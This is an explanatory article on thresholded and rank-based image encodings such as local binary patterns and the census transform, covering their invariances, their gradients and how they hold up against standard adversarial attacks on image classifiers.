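# Thresholded and rank-based image encodings and adversarial robustness

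## What do these encodings compute, and what counts as adversarial robustness?

A digital greyscale image is a grid of numbers, usually whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Thresholded and rank-based encodings discard most of this detail before a classifier receives the image. A thresholded encoding records only which side of a threshold a value, or a difference between two values, falls on. A rank-based encoding keeps the order of the pixels by brightness but not their values. The best known of these encodings, the local binary pattern (LBP), is both thresholded and rank-based, since it records whether each neighbour of a pixel is at least as bright as that pixel.

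Researchers in computer vision developed the comparison codes for recognising textures and matching pairs of stereo images. The order of brightness in a small patch stays the same under many changes of lighting or camera. Interest in these codes as a security measure came later, after the discovery that an attacker can make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it very slightly in a carefully chosen way. An encoding that removes small changes in grey value might also remove the attacker's changes, depending on exactly which changes it removes.

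### Codes that compare pixels

The standard statement of the LBP comes from Ojala, Pietikäinen and Mäenpää, in *Multiresolution Gray Scale and Rotation Invariant Texture Classification with Local Binary Patterns* (2002). Write $g_c$ for the grey value of a pixel and $g_0, \dots, g_{P-1}$ for the values of $P$ neighbours on a circle around it. Then

$$\mathrm{LBP} = \sum_{p=0}^{P-1} s(g_p - g_c)\,2^p, \qquad s(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & x \ge 0 \\ 0 & x < 0. \end{cases}$$

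Each neighbour contributes one bit, and the powers of two pack the bits into a single number. With eight neighbours there are 256 possible codes. Here is a patch to encode by hand:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 127 | 129 |
| 126 | **128** | 129 |
| 127 | 131 | 120 |

Read anticlockwise from the right, the neighbours are 129, 129, 127, 127, 126, 127, 131 and 120. Comparing each with the centre value of 128 gives the bits 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The bits have weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, so the code is 1 + 2 + 64 = 67.

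Repeating this at every pixel turns the image into a map of codes. Ojala and colleagues count how often each code occurs and classify a texture by the resulting histogram. They deliberately discard contrast, so a faint edge and a sharp edge of the same shape receive the same code. A neural network can also take the map itself as input or build the comparison into a layer. *Local Binary Convolutional Neural Networks* (Juefei-Xu, Boddeti and Savvides, 2016) does the latter with a smoothed version of the comparison.

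*From Local Binary Patterns to Pixel Difference Networks* (Su, Pietikäinen and Liu, 2023) lists sensitivity to noise among the disadvantages of the original operator. For example, in a perfectly flat patch all nine values are equal, and because ties count as 1, the code is 255, its maximum. Raising the centre by a single grey level, a change no viewer would notice, flips all eight comparisons and drops the code to 0.

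The census transform is nearly the same as LBP, but Zabih and Woodfill developed it for stereo matching in *Non-parametric Local Transforms for Computing Visual Correspondence* (1994), to find which pixel in the left image of a stereo pair corresponds to which pixel in the right one. It writes a 1 for every neighbour that is darker than the centre and a 0 otherwise. On the same neighbours, the census string is therefore the LBP string with each bit inverted, and it holds the same information. Zabih and Woodfill compare two census strings by their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. The rank transform keeps less information because it only counts the darker neighbours. In the patch above, five neighbours are darker than 128, so the rank is 5.

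Zabih and Woodfill use this patch to show the benefit of such codes, varying the bottom-right pixel from 0 to 255. The mean of the patch then ranges from 114 to 142 and its variance from 2 to 1,823, but the census string changes in only one bit and the rank only between 4 and 5. Each outer pixel takes part in one comparison, so it can change only one bit, however extreme its value. The centre pixel takes part in all eight, and Zabih and Woodfill name this reliance on it as a limitation of their method.

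### Why comparison codes survive a change of contrast

A monotone transformation applies one strictly increasing function $\varphi$ to every pixel value alike. Brightening the image, stretching its contrast and applying a gamma curve are all of this kind. The proof that the LBP ignores them takes two lines:

1. If $g_p \ge g_c$, then $\varphi(g_p) \ge \varphi(g_c)$; and if $g_p < g_c$, then $\varphi(g_p) < \varphi(g_c)$.
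2. So every bit $s(g_p - g_c)$ keeps its value, and with it the code.

The same argument covers the census transform, whose bits are inverted, and the rank transform, which sums those inverted bits. Zabih and Woodfill claim only that their transforms ignore changes in gain (multiplication by a positive constant) and bias (addition of a constant). The proof also covers nonlinear changes, because the graph of $\varphi$ need not be a straight line. For example, squaring every value in the patch above, dividing by 255 and rounding changes the centre to 64 and its neighbours to 65, 65, 63, 63, 62, 63, 67 and 56. This makes the patch about half as bright, but its code is still 67.

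The function has to be strictly increasing on the values actually stored, and rounding can break this condition. The squaring curve just used maps grey levels 10 and 11 to 0. A neighbour at 10 next to a centre at 11 had the bit 0, but after the transformation the two pixels tie and the bit becomes 1. Clipping at white creates the same kind of tie in bright regions.

The other qualification concerns the circular LBP, in which Ojala and colleagues place the diagonal neighbours on a true circle, between pixels, and estimate their values by interpolation. This can break the invariance to any monotonic transformation that they ascribe to the operator, because the average of transformed values generally differs from the transformed average. Suppose the centre is 100, the two adjacent side pixels are 60 and the corner pixel is 140. Bilinear interpolation at distance 1 gives the diagonal neighbour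 a value of about 103.4, so its bit is 1. If we take the square root of every pixel, the centre becomes 10 and the interpolated neighbour about 9.98, so the bit changes to 0 even though the order of the pixels is the same. The plain 3×3 code is exactly invariant to monotonic transformations because it compares only stored pixels. The circular version is exactly invariant to linear changes of brightness and contrast.

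### Codes with thresholds of a fixed size

One way to fix the problem in the flat patch is to ignore differences too small to be meaningful, as the local ternary pattern does. *FLEX-LBP* (Alimoussa and El Kaid, 2026) describes it as an LBP that replaces the zero threshold with a hand-tuned, symmetric dead zone, producing a three-valued code. For a dead zone of half-width $t$, a neighbour scores +1 if it is brighter than the centre by at least $t$, −1 if it is darker by at least $t$, and 0 otherwise. With $t = 5$, seven of the eight neighbours in the worked patch score 0, and the pixel at 120 scores −1 because it is eight levels below the centre.

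With this repair, the code is no longer invariant to every monotone transformation, because the dead zone has a fixed width in grey levels and such a transformation can change the differences between pixels. Adding a constant to every pixel still leaves the code unchanged, because the differences stay the same. But suppose the contrast doubles, so that every pixel moves to twice its old distance from 128. The pixel at 131 becomes 134, its difference from the centre grows from 3 to 6, and its score changes from 0 to +1.

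Thermometer encoding compares each pixel value with a fixed set of thresholds, rather than with other pixels, and writes a 1 for each threshold the value reaches. With thresholds at 51, 102, 153 and 204, a pixel at 128 becomes 1100. The encoding is not even invariant to brightness. Adding 30 to every pixel changes 128 to 158, which is encoded as 1110, and applying the squaring curve changes 128 to 64, which is encoded as 1000. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) include thermometer encoding in their survey of defences against attack, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

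| Encoding | What it compares | Output for the worked patch | Ignores a brightness shift | Ignores a contrast stretch | Ignores any monotone transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBP (plain 3×3) | neighbour with centre | 67 | yes | yes | yes |
| Census transform | neighbour with centre | the inverse of the LBP bits | yes | yes | yes |
| Rank transform | neighbour with centre, then counts | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
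| Local ternary pattern, t = 5 | difference with a fixed dead zone | seven 0s and one −1 | yes | no | no |
| Thermometer encoding | each pixel with fixed thresholds | 1100 for the centre pixel | no | no | no |

So if thermometer encoding resists an attack, invariance to monotone transformations cannot be the reason. It does share the hard threshold with the comparison codes.

### The attacker's budget and the standard attacks

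Wiyatno and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that looks ordinary to a person but is designed to make a model err. They illustrate this with a well-known photograph of a panda. A network classifies the photograph correctly, but adding a pattern too faint to see makes the network classify it as a gibbon with high confidence.

"Faint" needs a number. The usual convention gives the attacker a perturbation budget ε and lets every pixel value move by at most that much, up or down, independently of the others:

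$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the altered one. On CIFAR-10, the standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, or 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the attacker can change 3,072 numbers, each by up to about 3% of its range.

A monotone transformation such as a gamma curve may move a pixel by fifty grey levels, but it has to move equally bright pixels alike and keep the rest in order. The attacker doesn't have these constraints and may move each pixel up or down by as much as eight levels. In the worked patch, lowering the centre by 4 and raising the bottom-right pixel by 4 makes every neighbour at least as bright as the centre. This changes the code from 67 to 255 using half the permitted budget.

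Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly for every $x'$ within the budget. Testing every $x'$ is impossible, so experimenters run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might find more failures. Only a proof gives a lower bound. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this kind of test, includes a small network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between those figures, though it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Nearly all other models have only a measured figure.

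Most attacks follow a gradient. A network's loss $L$ measures how badly its answer misses the correct label $y$, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ tells how the loss changes when each pixel changes a little. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the best possible attack within the budget. Because it isn't, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. After each step, it brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within ε of its original value, then recomputes the gradient. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses typical settings of 20 and 100 steps, each of size ε/10.

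Experimenters can choose such settings badly, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack is a fixed bundle of four attacks meant to prevent this. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it is popular because its settings are fixed, it checks convergence automatically and its attacks are varied. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, each with a different loss function. FAB looks for the nearest point at which the model changes its answer. Square Attack alters random square regions of the image and keeps the changes that help, using only the model's outputs. The other three attacks need a gradient, which matters for encodings that don't have a useful one.

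On the defender's side the main technique is adversarial training. At each training step an attack such as PGD alters the current images, and the network learns from the altered versions:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \Big].$$

The inner maximization is over the attacker's perturbation δ, and the outer minimization is ordinary training of the network's weights θ. In practice, PGD only approximates the inner maximum.

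### How robust the best models are

RobustBench gives two robust accuracies for each model: the one under AutoAttack, and the lowest that anyone has credibly measured. As of April 2026 its list for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 contained these entries, all in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Best known figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no defence | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
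| PGD adversarial training (Madry and colleagues, 2018) | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| Top-ranked entry (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| The top-ranked model with MeanSparse added | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Neural ODE block on an adversarially trained network | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 |

The figure to compare any new defence against is therefore 73.71%. An undefended network scores zero. The record-holding model used adversarial training on a very large network and 300 million additional synthetic images, so it would be remarkable if an encoding came near that figure through a change to the input that takes little compute. A reported figure above the record should initially be treated with suspicion. The record has stood for some time, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same model first.

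Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names a different model as the most robust, the MeanSparse variant at 75.28%. The rankings disagree because they use different columns. MeanSparse adds an operator to a trained network that suppresses small deviations of its internal values from their mean. Under AutoAttack, the modified network is more robust than the original. Backward-pass substitution (BPDA) is an attack that uses the real network to compute the answer but replaces the operator with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Under BPDA, the figure falls to 73.10%, below the original model, so the improvement was an artefact of the measurement.

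Such corrections are rare on the list, where the two columns differ by more than a point for only four models. All four contain an unusual component that interferes with the gradient. Two use MeanSparse, one has the neural ODE block (a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation), and one uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Repeating Square Attack thirty times and running a gradient attack once more removed over half of the k-winners-take-all model's apparent robustness. Thresholded encodings of the input also interfere with the gradient. The leaderboard does not accept models whose gradient with respect to the image is generally zero, so a network that receives only hard comparison codes could not enter.

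Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 96 of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the list with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average drop of 7.59 points. The mean robust accuracy of all 98 was 53.44%. An encoding that discards contrast may well lower clean accuracy too, so robust accuracy alone is not enough to judge it.

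### Removed, or merely hidden?

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial images exist but the gradient does not lead an attacker to them. An attacker who searches differently can fool the masked model as easily as before. Wiyatno and colleagues describe several causes. Gradients can shatter because the model contains an operation without a usable derivative, they can vanish towards zero, or random steps in the model can obscure them. They also report that masking has often misled the field. For example, a group of defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 turned out, shortly after the acceptance decisions, to depend on it.

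Hard thresholds almost always remove the gradient that an attack such as FGSM needs, so the attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Suppose a classifier labels a single pixel "bright" when its value is 128 or more. Its output is flat on both sides of the threshold, so the gradient is zero everywhere else. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, and therefore returns the original image. With a budget of 8, FGSM fails on a pixel at 131, although lowering the value to 127 would change the label. It also fails on a pixel at 140, but there the classifier is robust, because the budget doesn't allow values below 132.

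A network with a thresholded or rank-based encoding could therefore survive an attack for two reasons. The encoding may remove adversarial images, so that perturbations within the budget no longer change the code enough to change the answer, as with the pixel at 140. Or the adversarial images may still exist, but the encoding hides the direction toward them, as with the pixel at 131. Both may well happen in a real network, on different images, so the question is how much of its measured robust accuracy remains once the attacker stops relying on the gradient of the hard threshold.

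## How do networks use pixel comparisons, and what happens to their gradients?

Several neural networks use the pixel comparisons of the LBP, but only some keep its hard threshold. The others pass on the size of each difference, which gives an attacker an ordinary gradient to follow but loses the invariance to contrast. Their designers wanted smaller, faster or more accurate networks, not protection against attacks.

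### Networks that drop the hard threshold

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, over an image. At each position a filter outputs the weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. Juefei-Xu and colleagues observed that the LBP consists of steps such a network already has:

1. Eight 3×3 filters compute the eight differences. Each has +1 at one neighbour, −1 at the centre and 0 elsewhere.
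2. A step function turns each difference into a bit.
3. A weighted sum with the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 packs the bits into a code.

Their local binary convolutional neural network (LBCNN) changes all three steps. It generates the filters at random, with a chosen share of non-zero entries, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. It replaces the step function with either a sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, or a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts only the weights of the final sum. If the filters are 3×3 and there are as many of them as input channels, the network has a ninth of the usual number of weights to learn.

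A network with random filters loses its invariance to brightness. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its entries. This sum is zero for a true difference filter. For a random filter, it is zero only half the time with two non-zero entries, and only three times in eight with four. If all nine entries are non-zero, the sum is never zero, because nine is odd.

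Putting the hard step back would not restore the invariance to monotone transformations either. A filter with four non-zero entries may compare the sums of two pairs of pixels, and a monotone transformation can change which sum is larger. For example, pixels of 100 and 100 have a larger sum than pixels of 20 and 170 (200 against 190). The squaring curve from the previous section turns the first pair into 39 and 39 and the second into 2 and 113, which makes the second sum larger (115 against 78).

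Peeples, Al Kharsa and colleagues (2024), in *Histogram Layers for Neural "Engineered" Features*, stay closer to the original LBP. Their neural LBP applies true difference filters, then a sigmoid or a ReLU, and combines the results with learned weights instead of powers of two. It then builds a soft histogram, in which a value $v$ adds $\exp(-\gamma^2 (v-\mu)^2)$ to the bin centred on $\mu$, so it also counts partly towards neighbouring bins. To imitate the LBP's rule for ties, they modify the ReLU so that a difference of zero gives 1.

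However, the ReLU keeps the size of every positive difference. In the worked patch from the previous section, three neighbours are brighter than the centre, by 1, 1 and 3 grey levels, and their weights are 1, 2 and 64. The ReLU version gives 1 + 2 + 3 × 64 = 195, where the LBP gives 67. Doubling the contrast raises the result to 390, which is beyond the last histogram bin, 255. Adding a constant to every pixel does not change the result as long as the filters compute differences, but they may stop doing so if they are trained further.

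Pixel difference convolution has no threshold at all, not even a smooth one. Su, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel Difference Networks for Efficient Edge Detection*, define it as

$$y = \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_i'),$$

where the $w_i$ are learned weights and each $(x_i, x_i')$ is a pair of pixels from the same small patch. In the central version $x_i'$ is always the centre pixel. The angular version compares neighbours next to each other around the circle, and the radial version compares pixels at different distances from the centre.

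This is equivalent to an ordinary convolution whose weights sum to zero. Multiplying out the brackets gives each pixel a single weight, and every pair contributes $+w_i$ to one pixel and $-w_i$ to another. Adding a constant to the image therefore leaves $y$ unchanged, while doubling the contrast doubles $y$. In the worked patch, central differences with all weights equal to 1 give −8, or −16 after the contrast is doubled.

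Su, Liu and colleagues built PiDiNet, an edge-detection network, from this operation. Its sixteen blocks cycle through central, angular, radial and ordinary convolution. The first layer takes central differences, so a constant added to every pixel cancels out before reaching later layers, except perhaps at the image border if the layer pads with zeros.

They also varied how many of the network's blocks used pixel difference convolution, and scored the results by agreement with human-drawn edges, with 1 as the maximum. The score was 0.772 with ordinary convolutions throughout, 0.775 with central differences in only the first block, and 0.767 with central differences in all sixteen blocks. They conjecture that too many differences discard useful information. The gaps are small, but they suggest that discarding absolute brightness at every layer makes edge detection worse.

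### Networks that keep it

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Pixel Difference Networks for Efficient Visual Representation Learning*, put the threshold back to make the network cheaper to run. Their binary version computes

$$y = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Sign}(x_i - x_i'), \qquad w_i \in \{-1, +1\},$$

where Sign gives +1 for zero or more and −1 otherwise. Earlier binary networks compared every value with one threshold for the whole image, which can turn all the pixels of a faintly textured patch into +1. Using a neighbouring value as the threshold preserves the texture.

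This operation would be exactly invariant to any monotone transformation if it compared stored pixels. The network Bi-PiDiNet is not invariant, because it begins with an ordinary convolution and compares values in the resulting feature maps. That convolution adds pixels together, so a gamma curve applied to the image does not act on the feature maps as a monotone function. Bi-PiDiNet also sends some channels through the older kind of binary convolution, which has a fixed threshold.

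LBPNet, introduced in *Local Binary Pattern Networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2018), uses comparisons more directly, replacing convolutions with them to avoid multiplication. Lin, Yang and colleagues estimated that this would cut energy use by a factor of 153. Each pattern starts with sampling points at random positions around a pivot pixel, and training moves them. If a sampled pixel is brighter than the pivot, its bit is 1. A fixed random table determines which input channel supplies each bit of the output, so the number of channels doesn't multiply from layer to layer.

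These codes are invariant to any monotone transformation because they compare two pixels of the same channel without interpolation. Lin and colleagues use only comparisons and memory access in the forward pass. But comparisons lose the smooth parts of an image, so the multiplication-free block appends its input to its output as extra channels. If the first block receives the image itself, the raw grey values are passed on with the codes and can reach the final classifier. In that case, only the codes are invariant, not the block's full output.

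FLEX-LBP, by Alimoussa and El Kaid, is a texture descriptor with 90 learned parameters, 30 in each of three branches for fine, medium and coarse detail. A branch has nine entries of a colour transform, four radii, eight angles, eight thresholds and one number of grey levels. For the direction $k$ around a pixel $p$, it computes the bit

$$\beta_k = \mathbf{1}\big[\tilde{x}_j(p + \Delta_k) - \tilde{x}_i(p) - \omega_k > 0\big].$$

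Here $\tilde{x}$ is the image after the colour transform, $i$ and $j$ are colour channels, $\Delta_k$ is the offset given by the learned radius and angle, and $\omega_k$ is the learned threshold. A second code records whether each difference is larger than the average for the image. FLEX-LBP counts both codes in exact histograms during and after training.

The comparisons lose invariances as the network learns. At the start, when $\omega_k = 0$, comparisons within one channel are invariant to an added constant and a linear change of contrast, but not to every monotone change in intensity, because the descriptor interpolates between pixels as the circular LBP does. Once $\omega_k$ moves away from zero, linear changes of contrast can affect them too, because the threshold is a fixed number of grey levels, as in the local ternary pattern. Comparisons between channels are invariant to an added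 constant only if the two rows of the colour transform have the same sum, which may not be true of a learned transform. They can also flip when the colour of the light changes, as they did in tests with changed lighting.

A non-zero threshold is useful in flat patches, where all differences are zero, the value at which an ordinary LBP comparison switches between 0 and 1. In a model trained on tissue images, the fine branch learned a negative threshold, which gives flat regions a steady code of all ones.

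### Which invariance survives

One might hope for a better comparison function that keeps the invariance to contrast and still reports something about the size of a difference. Fernandes and Cardoso (2017), in *Deep Local Binary Patterns*, prove that no such function of two pixels exists. They require a bit $b$ that stays the same under every positive gain $k_1$ and every added constant $k_2$:

$$b(k_1 x_c + k_2,\; k_1 x_p + k_2) = b(x_c, x_p).$$

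If two neighbours, $x_p$ and $x_q$, are both brighter than the centre $x_c$, then the map $x \mapsto k_1 x + k_2$ with $k_1 = (x_p - x_c)/(x_q - x_c)$ and $k_2 = (1 - k_1)\,x_c$ keeps the centre fixed and moves $x_q$ to $x_p$. The two neighbours must therefore have the same bit, however much brighter one is than the other. The same holds for any two darker neighbours. Apart from a free choice at ties, the only remaining functions are the order comparison, its reverse and the two constant functions.

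The same argument applies if $b$ is real-valued instead of a bit. A function with this invariance must take a single value for all brighter neighbours and a single value for all darker ones, and if it is also continuous, the two values must be equal. A smooth threshold therefore cannot be exactly invariant to contrast, and it comes close only where it is nearly flat. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the sigmoid $\sigma(10d)$ maps a difference of 100 grey levels to 0.981, and to nearly 1.000 after the contrast doubles. For a difference of 3 levels, doubling the contrast moves the output from 0.529 to 0.559, while the LBP bit is 1 both times.

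The table applies these checks to each design, leaving aside clipping and rounding.

| Design | What it computes | Invariance that survives | Gradient reaching the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 3×3 LBP | hard step of a difference | any monotone transformation | zero |
| LBCNN | sigmoid or ReLU of a random ±1 sum | none | ordinary |
| Neural LBP | sigmoid or ReLU of a difference | adding a constant, while the filters remain difference filters | ordinary |
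| Pixel difference convolution | weighted sum of differences | adding a constant | ordinary |
| Binary pixel difference convolution | sign of a difference | any monotone transformation of its own input; none for Bi-PiDiNet as a whole | zero through the comparisons |
| LBPNet | hard step of a difference | any monotone transformation for the codes; none once raw values bypass them | zero through the codes |
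| FLEX-LBP, zero thresholds, within a channel | hard step of an interpolated difference | adding a constant, linear change of contrast | zero |
| FLEX-LBP, learned thresholds, within a channel | hard step with a fixed offset | adding a constant | zero |
| FLEX-LBP, learned colour transform, between channels | hard step with a fixed offset | none | zero |

### The gradient of a threshold

Write $d = g_p - g_c$ for the difference between a neighbour and the centre, and $s(d)$ for its bit. The derivative of $s$ is the limit of

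$$\frac{s(d + h) - s(d)}{h}$$

as $h$ shrinks to zero. If $d$ is not zero, then any $h$ smaller in size than $d$ leaves the sign of $d + h$ unchanged, so the numerator is 0 and the derivative is 0. At $d = 0$, a small negative $h$ drops the bit from 1 to 0 and the quotient is $1/|h|$, which grows without limit, so no derivative exists. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel is a sum of terms that each contain a factor $s'(d)$. All these terms vanish away from ties, however strongly the loss depends on the bits.

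No encoding with full monotone invariance has a useful gradient, even if it is much more elaborate than the LBP. If the pixels of an image without ties change by so little that their order stays the same, some increasing function maps the old values to the new ones. Full monotone invariance means that this function doesn't change the encoding's output. The output is therefore constant in a small region around the image, and its gradient there is zero.

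The sigmoid $\sigma(\tau d)$ approaches the hard step as its steepness $\tau$ grows. Its derivative is

$$\tau\,\sigma(\tau d)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\tau d)\big),$$

which peaks at $\tau/4$ when $d = 0$ and shrinks roughly like $\tau e^{-\tau |d|}$ further away. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the slopes are:

| Difference in grey levels | τ = 10 | τ = 100 | τ = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |
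| 2 | 2.5 | 21.5 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 0.00000000002 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 0.0000003 | practically 0 |

A gentle sigmoid has a useful slope over a wide range, but its output approximates a bit poorly. Making it steeper improves the approximation but leaves almost no slope except next to the jump. Rounding can remove the remaining slope entirely. In the usual 32-bit format, $\sigma(z)$ rounds to exactly 1 once $z$ exceeds about 17, so the factor $1 - \sigma(z)$ in its derivative becomes exactly 0. With τ = 1000, this happens as soon as a neighbour is five grey levels brighter than the centre. An attack can therefore lose its gradient even when the network is mathematically differentiable.

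### The straight-through estimator

The zero derivative is also a problem for the designer. LBPNet has to learn where to sample, and FLEX-LBP has to learn its radii, angles and thresholds, all of which come before the hard step. Plain backpropagation, which carries the gradient back layer by layer from the loss, would leave these parameters at their starting values.

The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator, which *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) credits to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The network applies the hard threshold in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it treats the threshold as the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere. The resulting gradient is biased. Bengio and colleagues note that it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but that this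 is no longer guaranteed when it passes back through several layers.

FLEX-LBP uses the slope of a sigmoid instead. For a hard operation $q$ and a smooth stand-in $\tilde{q}$, the layer computes

$$q(u) + \tilde{q}(u) - \mathrm{sg}[\tilde{q}(u)],$$

where sg, the stop-gradient operator, returns its argument unchanged but has derivative zero. Going forwards, the last two terms cancel and leave the exact bit. Going backwards, the first and third terms contribute nothing, and the slope $\tilde{q}'(u)$ remains. With Alimoussa and El Kaid's setting of τ = 10 and a zero threshold, a neighbour 8 levels darker than the centre produces the bit 0, with no trace of the sigmoid's 0.42, yet the backward pass uses a slope of 2.4. LBPNet does much the same with a scaled hyperbolic tangent. It multiplies this slope by the change in brightness around the sampling point, which tells training which way to move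 the point.

*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) offers one explanation for why training with a substitute slope can work. If random noise were added to each difference before the threshold, the average bit would be a smooth function of the difference, and if the noise had a logistic distribution, that function would be the sigmoid. The substitute slope is therefore the true slope of a noisier comparison. For τ = 10, the standard deviation of the noise is about 46 grey levels, so FLEX-LBP learns as if its comparisons were far less exact than they are.

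*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019) gives a proof for a network with two linear layers, a hard threshold between them and normally distributed inputs. With a suitable stand-in for the threshold's derivative, the expected substitute gradient correlates positively with the gradient of the loss averaged over all possible inputs, so stepping against it lowers that loss. A poor stand-in makes training unstable near certain local minima. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but the instability also appeared in experiments on CIFAR-10.

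In FLEX-LBP the substitute can be wrong in another way. In the worked patch, the pixel with value 131 supplies the bit with weight 64. If it fell below the centre, the code would drop from 67 to 3. The backward pass instead compares how histogram bins 67 and 68 affect the loss and multiplies the result by 64. Even so, learning only the radii, angles and thresholds, with the colour transform and the number of grey levels frozen, raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on six texture benchmarks by an average of 3.55 points over the same descriptor with fixed settings.

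### Why training gets a gradient and an attack gets none

If the comparisons are fixed and applied at the input, as in a network that receives a map of LBP codes, training needs no substitute for the threshold's gradient, because the learned weights all come after the threshold. An attacker changes the pixels, which come before it, and the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero.

Learned comparisons do need the substitute gradient, and averaging helps there because all positions in all training images share the threshold $\omega_k$. Raising the threshold slightly flips the bits of pixel pairs whose differences lie just above it. Over many thousands of pairs, the share of ones falls almost smoothly, so there is an average slope for the estimator to approximate. By contrast, a single pixel in one image affects only sixteen bits in a 3×3 LBP, eight in its own code and one in each neighbour's,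 and most small changes to the pixel flip none of them.

Whether FGSM or PGD receives a useful gradient depends on how the model is implemented. An off-the-shelf attack differentiates the deployed model automatically. If that model contains a plain comparison, the result is a zero gradient or an error, and the attack has no gradient to use. If it still contains the training layer with its stop-gradient formula, the attack receives the substitute slope even if the attacker did nothing to add it. An attacker can also add a substitute deliberately, as in backward-pass substitution. Alimoussa and El Kaid recomputed the bits, codes and counts of FLEX-LBP with ordinary integer operations and reproduced the layer's output exactly. A classifier built on either version would give the same answer for every image and have the same true robust accuracy, but its measured accuracy under FGSM could be very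 different.

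## What can thresholds and monotone invariance guarantee against small perturbations?

The codes an attacker can reach depend only on the encoding, the image and the budget ε, so they are the same for two implementations of a model even if their gradients differ. For pixel comparisons, we can work out these codes with simple arithmetic.

Monotone invariance covers only changes that alter equally bright pixels by the same amount. A 32 × 32 greyscale image has 1,024 pixels but at most 256 grey levels, so some pixels must be equally bright. If an attacker changes two equally bright pixels by different amounts, no monotone transformation describes the change, and the invariance guarantees nothing about the code.

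### When a single bit can flip

Let $d = g_p - g_c$ be the difference between a neighbour and the centre. The attacker adds $a$ to the neighbour and $b$ to the centre, each between −ε and ε. The new difference is $d + a - b$, which can lie anywhere from $d - 2\varepsilon$ to $d + 2\varepsilon$.

1. If $d \ge 0$, the bit is 1. To turn it into 0, the attacker must push the difference below zero, and the lowest value within reach is $d - 2\varepsilon$. The bit is therefore safe exactly when $d \ge 2\varepsilon$.
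2. If $d < 0$, the bit is 0. To turn it into 1, the attacker must raise the difference to at least zero, and the highest value within reach is $d + 2\varepsilon$. The bit is therefore safe exactly when $d < -2\varepsilon$.

With ε = 8, a comparison can flip if the difference between its two values is from −16 to 15. The range is slightly asymmetric because ties count as 1. It is twice as wide as the range for a fixed threshold, because both values can move instead of only one. With a threshold of 128, only pixels from 120 to 135 can cross.

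The derivation ignores the limits at 0 and 255. This doesn't change the result for a single bit, because a pixel moving past its partner can reach a limit only if the partner started within 8 levels of the pixel.

Here is a patch whose centre is 120, with ε = 8. The last two columns show one possible attack, in which the centre moves to 122.

| Neighbour | Weight | Difference d | Bit | Can it flip? | Value after attack | New bit |
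|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 1 | −2 | 0 | yes | 122 | 1 |
| 121 | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes | 121 | 0 |
| 125 | 4 | 5 | 1 | yes | 121 | 0 |
| 140 | 8 | 20 | 1 | no | 140 | 1 |
| 119 | 16 | −1 | 0 | yes | 122 | 1 |
| 90 | 32 | −30 | 0 | no | 90 | 0 |
| 122 | 64 | 2 | 1 | yes | 121 | 0 |
| 200 | 128 | 80 | 1 | no | 200 | 1 |

The code changes from 2 + 4 + 8 + 64 + 128 = 206 to 1 + 8 + 16 + 128 = 153. All five vulnerable bits flip, although no pixel moves by more than 4 levels, half the budget. Moves of 3 levels could not flip all five. The pixel at 118 must end up at least as bright as the centre and the pixel at 125 darker than it, so the first must become brighter than the second, but moving each by 3 levels only brings them to 121 and 122.

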